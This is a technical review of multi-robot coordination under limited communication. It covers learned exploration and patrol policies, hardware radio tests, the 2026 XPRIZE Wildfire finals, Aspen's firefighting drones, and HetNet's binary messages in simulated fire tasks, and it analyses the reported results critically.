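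Training took about 78 hours, first on 10,000 easier maps and then on 6,000 harder ones. A mission counted as a success if every robot held 99% of the map within a step limit. Training on the harder maps raised the success rate on the most complex layouts from 35% to 87%. On plain corridor maps, the rate fell from 97% to 94% and missions took longer. According to the paper, this is likely because the robots had learned to wait for each other at junctions, which wastes time on maps where they only need to spread out.

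### What the policy gained

The main tests ran in Gazebo, a robotics simulator with more realistic vehicles and sensors than the training program. They compared the learned method with two handwritten ones. "Preplanned" robots agree on a meeting before they separate, while "Pursuit" robots chase a teammate when the estimated benefit outweighs the drawbacks. The table gives the volume mapped per metre driven, in cubic metres, averaged over three runs.

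| Environment | Robots | Preplanned | Pursuit | IR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 2 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| Indoor | 3 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Indoor | 4 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| Forest | 2 | 28.8 | 46.7 | 44.4 |
| Forest | 4 | 50.7 | 58.2 | 77.1 |
| Forest | 6 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 79.4 |
| Campus | 2 | not run | 31.0 | 26.8 |
| Campus | 4 | not run | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| Campus | 6 | not run | 35.0 | 37.3 |

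IR2 mapped 6.6% to 34.1% more volume per metre travelled than Pursuit in seven of the nine cases. The abstract presents these percentages as reductions in path length, but mapping 34.1% more per metre shortens the path for a given volume by about 25%. The smaller differences may be due to chance, because results varied widely between runs. With four robots in the forest, for example, IR2 averaged 77.1 with a standard deviation of 27.6. However, the averages leave out runs in which Pursuit stopped before finishing the map, so they overstate Pursuit's performance.

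Time matters more than distance to a trapped person. On the campus, Pursuit mapped more per second than IR2 at every team size.

Both defeats in the table came with teams of two in open terrain. The policy had trained in mazes, where robots do better when they separate early and meet late. By the time they meet, each robot's estimate of the other's position can be badly out of date. The network's inputs include a teammate's last known position but not how old that position is.

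Krogius, Haggenmiller and Olson account for silent teammates more carefully with a hand-designed method in *Decentralized Multi-Policy Decision Making for Communication Constrained Multi-Robot Coordination*. Each robot keeps a set of guesses about where a silent teammate might be and moves each guess forward at every step. It then simulates three simple search behaviours and follows the one it expects to finish soonest. In simulated coverage tasks, the method beat the alternatives on all four maps.

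Switching IR2 to the signal-strength model lowered its distance efficiency indoors by up to 29.8%, because robots could no longer exchange maps through walls. In the forest, efficiency rose by up to 56.5%, because signals travelled far between the trees. Tan and colleagues report these figures for IR2 alone, so its measured lead over Pursuit applies only to radios that work through walls.

In a hardware test, three wheeled robots ran the same trained network in a cluttered area of 25 by 10 metres. They carried mesh radios, but a distance rule limited contact to 3 metres. The robots separated, reconnected and merged their maps several times. The paper reports no times, success rates or comparisons with other methods for this test, so the test shows only that the software runs on real machines.

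IR2's task also differs slightly from a rescue. Its mission ends when all the robots have the map, and no term in the reward involves a base station. A robot that found a survivor early would therefore gain no reward for telling the crew outside.

### Losing teammates

IR2's finishing condition assumes that every robot survives. If one broke down out of range, the others would keep accumulating map surplus, and the trail could keep leading them to a place where no robot responds.

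Goeckner, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Distributed Coordination*, directly tested what happens when a team loses robots. In their task, robots patrol a set of points and try to minimise average idleness, the time since each point was last visited. Their policy, MAGEC, is a graph neural network, in which every node repeatedly combines its values with those of its neighbours. After ten rounds, a node's values reflect conditions up to ten steps away. The policy then scores each neighbouring point and chooses where to go. Each robot runs the whole policy itself, using its own information about the world, and the radio carries only updates such as teammates' positions.

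A robot that reaches a point receives a reward equal to that point's idleness divided by the average idleness, so visiting a neglected point brings a larger reward. At the end of a mission, every robot also receives a team reward, which is larger when the average idleness was lower. The experimenters trained the policy with four robots on one map and tested it with six on another. During each 30-minute test with losses, they removed two robots, one at a time, and let each message through with a fixed probability.

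When only 10% of messages arrived and robots could observe only 40 metres around them, MAGEC kept idleness lower than three earlier algorithms did once robots began to disappear. One of those, AHPA, sends a message only when a robot has been lost, and idleness rose steeply when that message failed to arrive. When no robots were lost, AHPA, which uses a fixed patrol order, sometimes did better than MAGEC.

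MAGEC had never lost a teammate in training. Goeckner's group found that it did not need to, probably because the policy depends only on the current situation and every robot runs the same network, whatever the size of the team. Performance did drop sharply when no messages arrived at all. When 10% of messages arrived, a robot still heard from each teammate about every ten seconds, or up to 180 times in a run, because robots sent their positions up to once a second. Messages were also lost independently of one another, with no long outages.

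In MAGEC, robots can also see when any nearby point was last visited, no matter which robot visited it. A mine would not provide this information, and the competing algorithms do not use it. The simulated searchers in *PILOC* (Liu, Feng and Zhang, 2025) have a similar advantage, since they can sense fading markers on ground that the team has recently crossed. Real robots would need to leave physical marks or get the same information by radio.

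Other work prepares for lost robots during training or makes the robots more independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) varies the number of drones in training, so that a failure leaves a team of a size the policy was trained on. In *Resilient Decentralized Ergodic Coverage for Scalable Multi-Robot Systems in Unknown Time-Varying Environments* (2026), losing four of six simulated robots multiplied the time to cover a map by 1.4 without communication and by 1.6 with it, well below the factor of 3 expected for a team one-third the size. But the losses were spread over the first 900 steps, and the teams covered the map in about 330 on average, so some of those robots may have failed after the map was covered.

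In a small hardware test from *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025), two palm-sized drones chased a third using a policy trained in simulation. The experimenters disabled one pursuer after 30 of 100 steps, and the other switched from blocking to direct pursuit. The disabled drone stayed where it was and still obstructed the target, which a drone that had crashed or flown off would not have done.

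### Placing relays and taking instructions

A team can also send some of its members to keep others connected. Fan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment*, trained simulated drones to position themselves as relays above moving users on the ground. Two drones can exchange messages only if the signal is at least 10 dB above the noise. Each drone combines its own information with the messages it receives, using learned weights that always add up to one, so it needs no placeholder for a neighbour it can't reach.

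With five drones, ten users and limited sensing, the policy kept 76% of users covered on average. Coverage fell to 65% without communication and rose only to 78% with unlimited communication, so messages helped considerably and losing some links mattered little. MAPPO, a standard multi-agent training method, reached 68% under the same limits as the full policy.

The reward counts a user as covered when any drone is close enough, even if that drone cannot reach another drone or a base to pass on the user's data. Each simulated mission lasts only 20 seconds, and there was no hardware test.

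In *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue*, Ravanbakhsh and Moradi (2026) gave a robot team instructions in everyday language. A large language model converts an order, such as one to avoid a chemical spill, into priorities. A learned high-level policy then picks a strategy, and lower-level policies move two drones and two ground robots. In a two-dimensional simulation, the team rescued 88% to 92% of victims, compared with 65% to 70% for a similar system without language. Some of that gain may come from information in the operator's instructions, which could include likely victim locations and hazards.

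The robots coordinate through a shared workspace that collects everyone's observations, and the design assumes at least intermittent contact. Performance fell to about 55% of the full system's when the experimenters removed the workspace, and to 62% when they removed language. The most helpful component therefore depends on the radio. Nobody has run this system on real robots.

Both studies mainly compare learned systems with other learned systems, which can make a weak method look strong. *PA-SaR* (2026) includes a model-predictive controller, which plans by calculating the consequences of possible moves. Across 250 simulated rescue tests, the controller succeeded in 94%, compared with 43% for pure reinforcement learning, which also averaged 118 collisions per test. Adding a safety filter eliminated the collisions but reduced the success rate to 30%. The learned policy's advantage was that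 it took 12 milliseconds per decision, compared with 274 for the controller.

### Learned policies on real radios

*A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies* (Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative hardware test, which is also one of the oldest. Five wheeled robots had to drive through a narrow gap in a wall and regroup on the other side. Each robot had only its own position and goal, plus the messages it received from the others. Unlike in MAGEC, the graph network was distributed across the robots, so every exchange between its nodes had to travel by radio. The same policy ran in five arrangements, with 192 attempts on the real robots in each of the last four.

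| Where the policy ran | Attempts without a collision in which all robots arrived |
|---|---|
| Simulation | 95.8% |
| One central computer | 90.1% |
| Separate copies on one computer | 85.9% |
| On the robots, through a Wi-Fi router | 59.4% |
| On the robots, radio to radio | 70.3% |

Using real wheels and motors reduced performance by about 6 percentage points, and letting the copies run out of step reduced it by another 4. The largest drop came when the robots had to send messages wirelessly, in a laboratory where they were all within a few metres of each other.

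The default network settings had made communication worse. Wi-Fi resends a message when no acknowledgement arrives, and these repeats clog the channel. In a bench test at 200 messages a second, just 44% got through. The team switched to broadcasting with few repeats, after which about 84% arrived within 20 milliseconds and the rest were lost. A steering policy can tolerate these losses because a fresher message soon follows.

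Blumenkamp and colleagues attribute the collisions to delay, and adding delay in a simulation did lower the success rate. However, their bench test suggests that messages in the radio-to-radio arrangement either arrived promptly or were lost. Lost messages may therefore have contributed as much as delay, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Later tests went better, partly because they relied less on the radio. *A Scalable Multi-Robot Framework for Decentralized and Asynchronous Perception-Action-Communication Loops* (2023) put a learned policy on 20 real quadrotors that spread out to cover an area, with no common clock for their messages. In *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* (2026), a learned planner on four drones took 51 to 134 milliseconds per decision, mostly spent waiting for messages, and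 the drones covered their goals about as quickly as in simulation. A conventional controller flew the drones between decisions. The real delays were within the range already simulated, which went up to 0.2 seconds.

*NeuroMesh* (Zhou, Shetye and colleagues, 2026) describes general software for running such policies over mesh radios, tested on teams of up to five ground and aerial robots. Every message carries a time stamp and a sequence number. The receiver keeps only the newest message from each neighbour and deletes any that exceed an age limit, so that old data is not mistaken for current data. Engineers choose whether a policy with missing messages continues with the neighbours it has, continues with none, or waits until all the required messages arrive. Waiting suits tasks that need every input, such as combining several camera views. For a robot deep in a mine, waiting could mean making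 no decisions until contact returns, unless another part of the software takes over.

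## Wildfire drones: the 2026 XPRIZE finals and the Aspen trial

Firefighting drones have less time than search robots. In June 2026, teams flying in the XPRIZE Wildfire finals near Nenana, Alaska, had a ten-minute deadline. XPRIZE is a non-profit that offers cash prizes for solving hard technical problems. Its wildfire competition offered $11 million, partly for detecting fires from space and partly for machines that find and extinguish fires on their own.

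In the test, which Mouallem describes from the airfield in *How to win an XPRIZE*, each system kept watch for eight hours. Once a controlled burn was alight, the system had ten minutes to find it somewhere within 1,000 square kilometres and put it out, with no pilot flying towards the flames. Volunteers from the University of Alaska also lit decoys, such as a barbecue or a campfire, which the drones had to leave alone, and stood by to extinguish any fire the machines missed. Each team faced up to three real fires, according to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026). The University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska* gives the search area as 700 square kilometres, not 1,000.

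### What ten minutes allows

The time limit covers the whole sequence from ignition to extinction:

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{report}}+t_{\text{confirm}}+t_{\text{assign}}+t_{\text{fly}}+t_{\text{extinguish}}\le 10\ \text{minutes}$$

If everything before take-off takes four minutes and putting the fire out takes one, five minutes remain for flight. At 20 metres per second a drone covers 6 kilometres in that time, so one launch site can serve a circle of about 113 square kilometres. Covering 1,000 square kilometres then takes at least nine launch sites, and more in practice because the circles have to overlap. A team with all its drones at one airfield can meet the deadline only if the fire starts nearby.

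Searching from the air is no easier. An aircraft flying at 30 metres per second and viewing a strip 2 kilometres wide covers 3.6 square kilometres a minute, so a team would need 56 of them to view every point in the search area once every five minutes. Towers and ground sensors can watch continuously, which is probably why all three systems tested included them.

A fire report needs a position, a time and some measure of confidence, which fit into a few dozen bytes, whereas the maps that robots sent in the Subterranean Challenge could fill a whole channel. A fire team can therefore manage with little bandwidth, although live video for a human to check would need much more. The team does need coverage almost everywhere, because each sensor or launch site that is out of contact leaves part of the forest unprotected.

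### The teams and how their data travelled

Fifteen of the 29 qualified teams reached the semifinals. XPRIZE's *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* listed five finalists in January. Two of them, FireSwarm Solutions and Data Blanket, dropped out before the tests. FireSwarm's co-founder told Mouallem that the company had raised money and wanted to focus on getting its product to customers. AURA Foresight, a merger of two former semifinalists from Britain and Australia, took an open place a few weeks before the finals.

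Wildfire Quest, a partnership of Californian high school students and professional drone companies, did travel to Alaska. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not approved Wildfire Quest's capsule for dropping suppressant, so the team improvised with vacuum-sealed bags released through a trapdoor. It withdrew hours before its test, and XPRIZE would not tell Mouallem why. That left Anduril, Dryad Networks and AURA. The withdrawals give no evidence of whether the radio links were reliable.

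The German company Dryad first detects fires with solar-powered sensors that measure carbon monoxide, fine particles and other products of smouldering wood. According to Dryad Networks (2026), the sensors communicate over the company's own mesh network and directly by satellite, so they can work without mobile coverage. An alarm launches an observation drone, which locates the fire with an infrared camera. Another drone then brings up to 100 litres of suppressant and, according to XPRIZE, stays connected to the network throughout.

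AURA put cameras on boom lifts and used commercial drones from DJI. When a camera detects smoke, the software estimates the fire's location by following the camera's line of sight until it meets the ground on an elevation map. With only one camera, this estimate can be very inaccurate. If the camera is 30 metres above flat land and the smoke is 10 kilometres away, an error of a tenth of a degree in the camera's downward angle can give an estimated distance anywhere from about 6 to 24 kilometres. A second camera elsewhere removes most of that uncertainty, because the fire must lie where the two lines of sight cross, but only if both reports reach the same computer. A small drone then checks the site with a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder. If the fire is real, coordination software sends larger drones carrying balloons of suppressant.

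Anduril, an American defence company, had the most varied equipment. It used a ground tower with infrared sensors, aircraft that scanned wide areas, and other aircraft with thermal cameras that confirmed and located fires. According to XPRIZE, this mix was meant to cover gaps caused by terrain, tree canopy and blocked lines of sight. Anduril's software, Lattice Fire, combined the detections and sent the closest Ghost-X drone to the fire. The drone confirmed the fire's position with its own infrared sensor on the way, then dropped balls of fire retardant while the other aircraft watched for new spot fires.

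These systems rely on machine learning for much of their recognition, but it is less clear whether they use it for coordination. An engineer can write the rule for sending the closest drone in one line, and Dryad's sequence of alarm, inspection and attack is equally simple. AURA's swarm software is the most likely to use a learned coordination policy, but neither XPRIZE nor the University of Bristol mentions one. The finals therefore test communication and autonomy in the field, but provide only weak evidence about learned coordination.

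### Two missed fires and a late one

Anduril failed to detect either of its first two test fires. When it had less than two of its eight hours left, the judges let it choose between withdrawing, demonstrating only its suppression drones, and making one more attempt. It chose to try again. Mouallem describes the company as struggling to make its machines' observations agree.

That description suggests a problem with sensor fusion, or combining reports. Decoys make this difficult. Suppose two independent sensors each detect a real fire 80% of the time and mistake a campfire for one 10% of the time. If the software acts when either sensor raises an alarm, it catches 96% of real fires but attacks 19% of campfires. If it waits for both, it attacks only 1% of campfires but catches only 64% of real fires. If each report also has a 10% chance of getting lost, waiting for both catches only 52% of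 real fires, because a lost report has the same effect as no detection.

A missed fire can thus have several causes that look the same from outside. If no sensor registered the heat or smoke, detection failed. If a tower registered it but the report never reached Lattice Fire, the link failed. If the reports arrived but the software rejected them because they disagreed, coordination failed even though the sensors and radios worked. Engineers can tell these causes apart by comparing each sensor's log with the log at the base. XPRIZE's recap doesn't include these logs, and a reporter's impression can't establish the cause, so the two misses are not evidence that Anduril's radio links failed.

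Dryad's network of 170 sensors detected and confirmed the fire within 12 minutes and ignored every decoy, according to Dryad Networks' own press release, *Dryad榮獲國際XPRIZE野火獎（XPRIZE Wildfire Award）自動野火偵測與滅火獎* (2026). If confirmation took the full 12 minutes, the time limit had passed before the suppression drone could put out the fire.

The mesh network may have had little to do with the delay, because a sensor cannot send an alert until gas from the fire reaches it. If Dryad had spread 170 sensors evenly over 1,000 square kilometres, they would have stood about 2.4 kilometres apart, and a fire could have started as far as 1.7 kilometres from the nearest one. Gas drifting at 3 metres per second needs more than nine minutes to cover that distance, even when the wind blows straight towards the sensor. Dryad may well have placed its sensors better than that.

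The effect of two extra minutes depends on the wind. If the edge of a fire advances 1 metre a minute in all directions, it is 63 metres long after 10 minutes and 75 after 12. A 100-litre load then provides 1.6 litres per metre at 10 minutes and 1.3 at 12, a modest difference. If the edge advances 5 metres a minute, the same load provides only about 0.3 litres per metre at either time, and even the ten-minute target may be too slow.

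In Dryad's July announcement, its chief executive, Carsten Brinkschulte, called detecting fires within minutes and extinguishing them before they become catastrophic "a reality". But the September release describes the drone's attack on the fire as a proof of concept, and Dryad plans pilot operations for 2027 and a product for 2028. Neither announcement gives the time when the fire was out. XPRIZE describes AURA's equipment but not how the test went.

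### What the awards recognised

No team won the grand prize, which XPRIZE had set at $3.5 million (*Fighting Fire with Innovation*). The judges divided $2.5 million among the three teams for "distinct breakthroughs across the autonomous wildfire response cycle", according to the XPRIZE announcement that MyRadar (2026) reposted. Dryad received $800,000, and *Award for Bristol drones that target wildfires with autonomous response* (Attwood, 2026) reports that AURA received $500,000.

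Those two awards leave $1.2 million for Anduril, but Mouallem puts its winnings at $2.2 million. The extra $1 million matches a bonus prize for accurate and rapid detection, sponsored by Lockheed Martin. Adding that bonus and the $1.05 million for space-based detection to the other awards gives the $4.55 million total that XPRIZE (2026) announced. Anduril probably won the bonus, despite missing its first two fires. If it did, the judges must have seen better detection than those misses, but an award can't replace published detection times.

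### Seneca's drones in Aspen

The Aspen Fire Protection District in Colorado is taking a much more supervised approach. It plans to be the first fire department to operate large firefighting drones independently, possibly starting in 2027. The drones, from the Californian company Seneca, measure about 10 by 12 feet (3 by 3.7 metres), according to NPR's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (2026). Seneca designed them to work in a swarm, and five together carry 500 to 1,000 gallons of finished foam. Over a fire, AI-supported sensors estimate distance and wind speed, and the drone adjusts the angle and speed of its jet to match.

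So far, crews have used the drones only on prescribed burns in California, with help from Seneca's staff. At a training session in August 2026, NPR saw a volunteer firefighter control one drone while colleagues watched on a tablet. Flying one drone by hand does not show how five would divide a fire between them, or what they would do if one stopped receiving messages.

In late October the FAA granted Aspen Fire a waiver to fly the drones in Pitkin County once training is complete. The drones can fly up to 200 feet (61 metres), but not over populated areas, and someone must keep them in sight at all times. To send one over a ridgeline, the department needs a person on top or on the far side who can watch it and communicate with the pilots.

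These conditions are poorly suited to Aspen's plan. Andy Fisher, the department's deputy chief, wants to send drones to remote lightning strikes before firefighters can get there. If an observer can follow a drone for 2 kilometres in each direction, a flight to a fire 8 kilometres away needs at least two observers along the route, and the last must stand within 2 kilometres of the fire. Each observer also needs a working radio, so the rule replaces one long link to the drone with links between people. However, the observers can give the pilot information about the drone without relying on its transmitter.

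Seneca's founder, Stuart Landesberg, compares the drones to a self-driving taxi, "a flying Waymo", and calls them "the next best thing" to helicopters at a hundredth of the cost. He does not claim that they can replace air tankers on big fires. Aspen expects to pay about $2.5 million over five years, with money from private donors.

Joe Stutler, who has nearly 60 years of firefighting experience and spent decades as an incident commander, has no connection with Seneca or Aspen Fire. He likes the idea of drones that spare pilots some of the risk and fly at night, when crewed aircraft are often grounded. But he told NPR that he had not seen any results and has rarely seen even a 3,000-gallon water drop put out a fire. He expects to need firefighters on the ground however well the drones work.

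The drones deliver even less water than the comparison of volumes suggests, because 1,000 gallons of finished foam is partly air. But Stutler's experience comes largely from fires already big enough to call for aircraft, and Seneca's drones might do better on a single smouldering tree. Prescribed burns cannot show whether they would, because crews choose the weather and prepare the edges beforehand. A useful trial would compare similar new ignitions with and without drones and record how many grew.

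### Coverage and shared airspace

Aspen's ridgelines block radio signals as well as the pilot's view. Over flat, open ground, a drone at 61 metres has a radio horizon of about 32 kilometres. If it descends behind a ridge that rises 150 metres above the valley floor, it is nearly 90 metres below the crest and has no direct path to a pilot on the other side. Flying higher would help, but the waiver does not allow it. The team then needs a relay on the ridge, another drone in the air or a satellite link. Mobile networks do not solve the problem in the remote places where early detection is most valuable.

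Drones at a real fire must also avoid crewed aircraft, since helicopters and tankers may arrive while they are working. The finals in Alaska did little to test this because a university test centre managed the surrounding airspace. A helicopter flying at 50 metres per second and a drone flying at 15 can approach each other at up to 65 metres per second, so if a position report is ten seconds old, the estimated distance between them can be wrong by 650 metres. A low altitude limit for drones keeps them away from most aircraft without any radio messages, but helicopters also fly low to fill buckets and drop water.

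NASA's ACERO project (Advanced Capabilities for Emergency Response Operations) works on this problem. In March 2025, its researchers took portable airspace-management units to the hills of Monterey County, California. Each unit contains a computer, a receiver for the positions that crewed aircraft broadcast, and a radio for sharing drone flight plans with other units. A drone overhead relays messages between the units so they don't depend on the internet.

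The tests support bringing a network to the fire instead of counting on one being there. They also show that such a network is vulnerable to losing its relay drone. A receiver can pick up a nearby aircraft's broadcast directly, even when the units have lost contact with each other, but flight plans from a crew behind the next ridge arrive only while the relay drone is in the air and in range of both sides. Without it, a pilot's screen could show an approaching helicopter but not another crew's drone, so the pilot could not assume that an empty area on the screen was clear of aircraft. Pilots would need to see how old the information is, as well as where the other aircraft are.

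### A loaded drone without contact

A search robot that loses contact can usually stop or drive back. For a drone carrying 100 litres (about 100 kg) of liquid, each of the usual fail-safes has a drawback. Hovering drains the battery and keeps the drone in airspace that a helicopter may need. Landing in dry forest could damage the battery and start another fire. Continuing to the target could endanger a ground crew that has arrived since the last message.

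Flying home has a less obvious problem, which follows from Landesberg's figures. He gives the drones a range of 5 to 10 miles loaded and twice that empty. Suppose that means total distance flown, and call the loaded range $R$. A drone that flies out a distance $D$, drops its load and returns empty uses $D/R$ of its battery on the way out and $D/2R$ on the way back, so

$$\frac{D}{R}+\frac{D}{2R}\le 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D\le \tfrac{2}{3}R$$

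If a drone has to bring its load home, the fire can be no further away than half the drone's loaded range, or $D\le\tfrac{1}{2}R$. With a loaded range of 8 kilometres, a drone could drop its load on a fire 5.3 kilometres away and return empty. If it lost contact just before the drop and turned back fully loaded, it would run out of power 2.7 kilometres short of home. Hovering over the fire would increase the shortfall.

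The drone therefore needs enough energy to follow whatever the lost-link rules for fire aircraft prescribe. Operators can limit flights to half the loaded range, which cuts the area the drones can reach by almost half. Or they can have the drone release its load before turning back, but it must do so where nobody is standing, and operators cannot confirm that a site is clear once the link is lost.

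Neither NPR nor XPRIZE describes what these drones do in that situation. In a review of technology for finding and fighting wildfires, Baydemir (2026) argues for machines that can act on their own when communication fails, while human operators keep the power to approve and override their actions. These two aims conflict once the link is lost, because operators can no longer override the drone. Before take-off, operators could approve a drop for one location and only a few minutes. If contact failed and the approval expired, the drone would fly to a release point chosen in advance, empty its tank and return.

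## Simulated firefighting teams that learn what to transmit

The XPRIZE finals provided little evidence about learned coordination. In simulation, however, researchers have trained firefighting teams that also develop their own messages. These messages can be very short, which suits a weak radio link, but people cannot read them.

### Early policies for firefighting drones

Learning methods for fighting simulated forest fires go back to at least 1998 (Schaap, 2019). Haksar and Schwager (2018) applied them to a team of drones in *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fighting Forest Fires*. They modelled the fire as a factored Markov decision process, which describes the forest through many small parts instead of one enormous table.

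Even so, they showed that nobody could compute an exact solution and that many approximations were also infeasible. If each tree can be healthy, burning or burnt, a forest of 10 by 10 trees already has $3^{100}$ possible states, or about $5\times10^{47}$. They therefore trained a neural network that each drone could use with only local information. Shen and Curtis report in *Firehose* that the networks were deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each available action, and that each drone had nine actions. The learned policy beat a hand-tuned rule in simulation and worked with various forest sizes and numbers of drones. Mobile robots also used the policy to fight a simulated fire in the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

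Learned policies do not always beat simple rules. Shen and Curtis trained a single decision-maker to choose which patch of forest to protect in a simulator that includes wind, slope and vegetation. When fires started in random places, none of their policies matched two simple rules within 5 million training steps, though the best came close after 20 million. *Safe Coordination of Human-Robot Firefighting Teams* (2019) omitted its learned baseline from the results because the baseline had produced nothing meaningful.

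### How HetNet builds a message

In *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination*, Seraj, Paleja and colleagues (2026) use a system called HetNet to train teams with two classes of robot. Perception robots can see nearby fire, but only action robots can put it out. The action robots cannot sense fire at all, so local information is not enough for them. The article first appeared in a journal in 2024, and the 2026 version accompanies a code release.

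At each step, a robot's network turns a set of grids into a list of numbers, $h$. The grids mark the robot's own position and, for a perception robot, what its sensors detect nearby. Image-processing layers handle the grids, and a memory unit carries over information from earlier steps. The length of $h$ doesn't depend on the map's size, so engineers can use a trained policy on a larger map without adding weights.

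An encoder then reduces $h$ to a few numbers and turns each into a 0 or a 1. These bits are the message. A robot $j$ of class $i$ combines the messages it receives with its own information:

$$h'_j=\sigma\Big(W_i h_j+\sum_k \alpha_{jk}\,D_i\,b_k\Big)$$

Here $b_k$ is the string of bits from robot $k$, $D_i$ is the decoder for the receiver's class, $W_i$ processes the receiver's own information, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The attention weights $\alpha_{jk}$ set how much each sender counts and add up to one across senders of the same class. HetNet repeats this exchange several times before each move. The last round produces a probability for every available action.

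The binary codes were added later. In *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Networks for Learning Diverse Communication* (Seraj, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the agents still sent lists of real numbers.

### Training through zeros and ones

The sender has to learn to transmit bits that help the receiver. In simulation, all the networks run in one program, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the sender's encoder would affect the receiver's action and adjust the encoder accordingly. Using a hard threshold to turn the encoder's output into bits would block that calculation, because a small change in the output almost never flips a bit.

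HetNet gets around this with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. For one bit with score $x$, it amounts to adding random noise $g$ and computing

$$y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+g)/\tau}}$$

where a small $\tau$ pushes $y$ towards 0 or 1. In the usual binary version, the network transmits the rounded value of $y$, but the training calculation uses the slope of the smooth curve. Suppose $x=0.4$, $g=0.1$ and $\tau=0.5$. Then $y$ is 0.73 and the network sends a 1. Raising $x$ by 0.1 raises $y$ by about 0.04, so the algorithm still learns which way to push the score, even though the transmitted bit stays the same.

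All the robots share one reward, and a critic with access to the whole map guides the training. The algorithm also limits how far any single update can shift the action probabilities. With this limit, HetNet did at least 305% better on the medium-sized maps than with the group's previous training method.

### Scores against other learned teams

The researchers tested HetNet on two grid games. In one, perception robots look for a stationary prey that an action robot must capture. In the other, FireCommander, the robots must find and extinguish a spreading fire. The small maps have 5 by 5 cells, two perception robots and one action robot. The largest map in the prey game has 20 by 20 cells and ten robots.

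HetNet finished in fewer steps than four other learned methods (CommNet, IC3Net, TarMAC and MAGIC) over 100 trials with matching starting positions. The abstract gives its improvement over the next-best method as 5.84% to 707.65%, while the results section gives 5.91% to 1,131% over the baselines on small maps. No team can save more than 100% of its steps, so these percentages presumably count the extra steps the other method needed, and 707.65% would mean about eight times as many steps.

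The largest figures are hard to interpret because none of the four baselines learned the fire task. A team that never finishes runs until the step limit, so the percentage depends on where the experimenters set that limit. Seraj, Wang and colleagues had reported gains of 8.1% to 434.7% in the 2022 conference version, *Learning Efficient Diverse Communication for Cooperative Heterogeneous Teaming*. When the group reran that version's training method from its public code, the scores did not fully match the published ones. They suspect that details missing from the earlier paper caused the mismatch, and report that the ranking of the methods held.

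HetNet was not tested against a handwritten rule. On a 5 by 5 map, two perception robots could sweep the cells in a fixed order and send the action robot the coordinates of any fire. Given the results for Shen and Curtis's policies, such a rule might be hard to beat.

The evidence that training carries over to larger maps is better. On the medium pursuit map, a policy trained from scratch needed about 15 million samples to get below 20 steps per mission, while one first trained on the small map needed about 3 million.

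### The simulated fire

Seraj, Wu and Gombolay (2020), in *FireCommander*, built the fire game on a simplified version of FARSITE, a fire-growth program that US land agencies use. The full program needs detailed data on geography and terrain, as *A Distributed Control Framework for a Team of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2017) explains. In the game, each burning point moves with the wind at a speed of

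$$C=R\left(1-\frac{L}{L+\sqrt{L^2-1}}\right)$$

where $R$ depends on the fuel and $L$ rises with the wind speed. If $R$ stays fixed, this formula gives no spread at all in still air, $0.49R$ at a wind speed of 5 and $0.50R$ at 10. A strong wind therefore moves the fire hardly any faster than a moderate one, whereas real fires often outrun crews because of strong wind.

In the full game, robots also have limited batteries and water tanks, and a perception robot at its highest altitude detects only 40% of the fires in view. HetNet's main text does not specify which of these limits its grid version keeps.

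*A Distributed Control Framework* argues that the accuracy of its fire model does not affect its hand-written controller. That argument is much weaker for a learned policy, because training fits the policy to the simulated fire. More realistic simulators exist, but training needs many runs, and Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues (2025) call the speed of existing simulators a severe limitation. They built a faster one, JaxWildfire. An easier precaution is to vary the simulated fire during testing. *Scheduling and Routing with Degradation-Triggered Job Arrivals* (2026), which plans routes for firefighting drones, tested 13 spread rates, from 30% slower to 30% faster than its standard rate. HetNet's robustness tests varied only the radio conditions.

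### The simulated radio

In HetNet's main tests, every message between robots in range arrives intact within the same time step, and no robot has to wait for the channel. Hu, Zhang and colleagues simulated more realistic wireless conditions, and their agents learned to decide when to transmit based partly on the state of the channel.

HetNet's policy tolerates some corruption in its 16-bit messages, which the paper tests by flipping random bits. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.24 dB, the paper's formula gives an error rate of 2% per bit, so about 28% of the messages contain at least one wrong bit. The team performed 4.57% worse at that ratio than with a perfect channel.

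A packet radio would discard any packet damaged by the same noise. With a 28-byte header and no error correction, a 2% bit error rate would spoil more than 99% of packets. Real radios correct errors, so they would lose far fewer, but the policy would still have to handle missing codes instead of slightly wrong ones.

Performance fell considerably when the noise increased with distance, even with a strong signal. That test was milder than open air, because its formula weakens the signal by only 3 dB for each doubling of distance, compared with 6 dB in free space. All the noise tests used the small pursuit game, not the fire task.

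### What short codes save

Seraj and colleagues report that binary messages cut the number of bits per round by a factor of 200 compared with methods that send real numbers. For a larger example, take ten robots that each broadcast ten times a second. If a message holds 256 numbers of 32 bits, the team sends

$$10\times10\times256\times32=819{,}200\ \text{bits per second}$$

With 32-bit codes it sends 3,200, which is 256 times less. But each packet also needs a header, which takes 28 bytes (224 bits) with the common internet protocols UDP and IPv4.

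| | 256 numbers | 32-bit code |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per message | 8,192 | 32 |
| Team total without headers (bits per second) | 819,200 | 3,200 |
| Team total with headers (bits per second) | 841,600 | 25,600 |

The headers reduce the saving to a factor of 33. Wi-Fi adds its own header and waiting time to every packet, so the saving in airtime is smaller still. The benefit also depends on the link. The 814-metre Wi-Fi HaLow hop, at 0.15 megabits per second, could have carried the codes but not the lists of numbers. MARBLE's underground mesh, at about 10 megabits per second, could have carried either.

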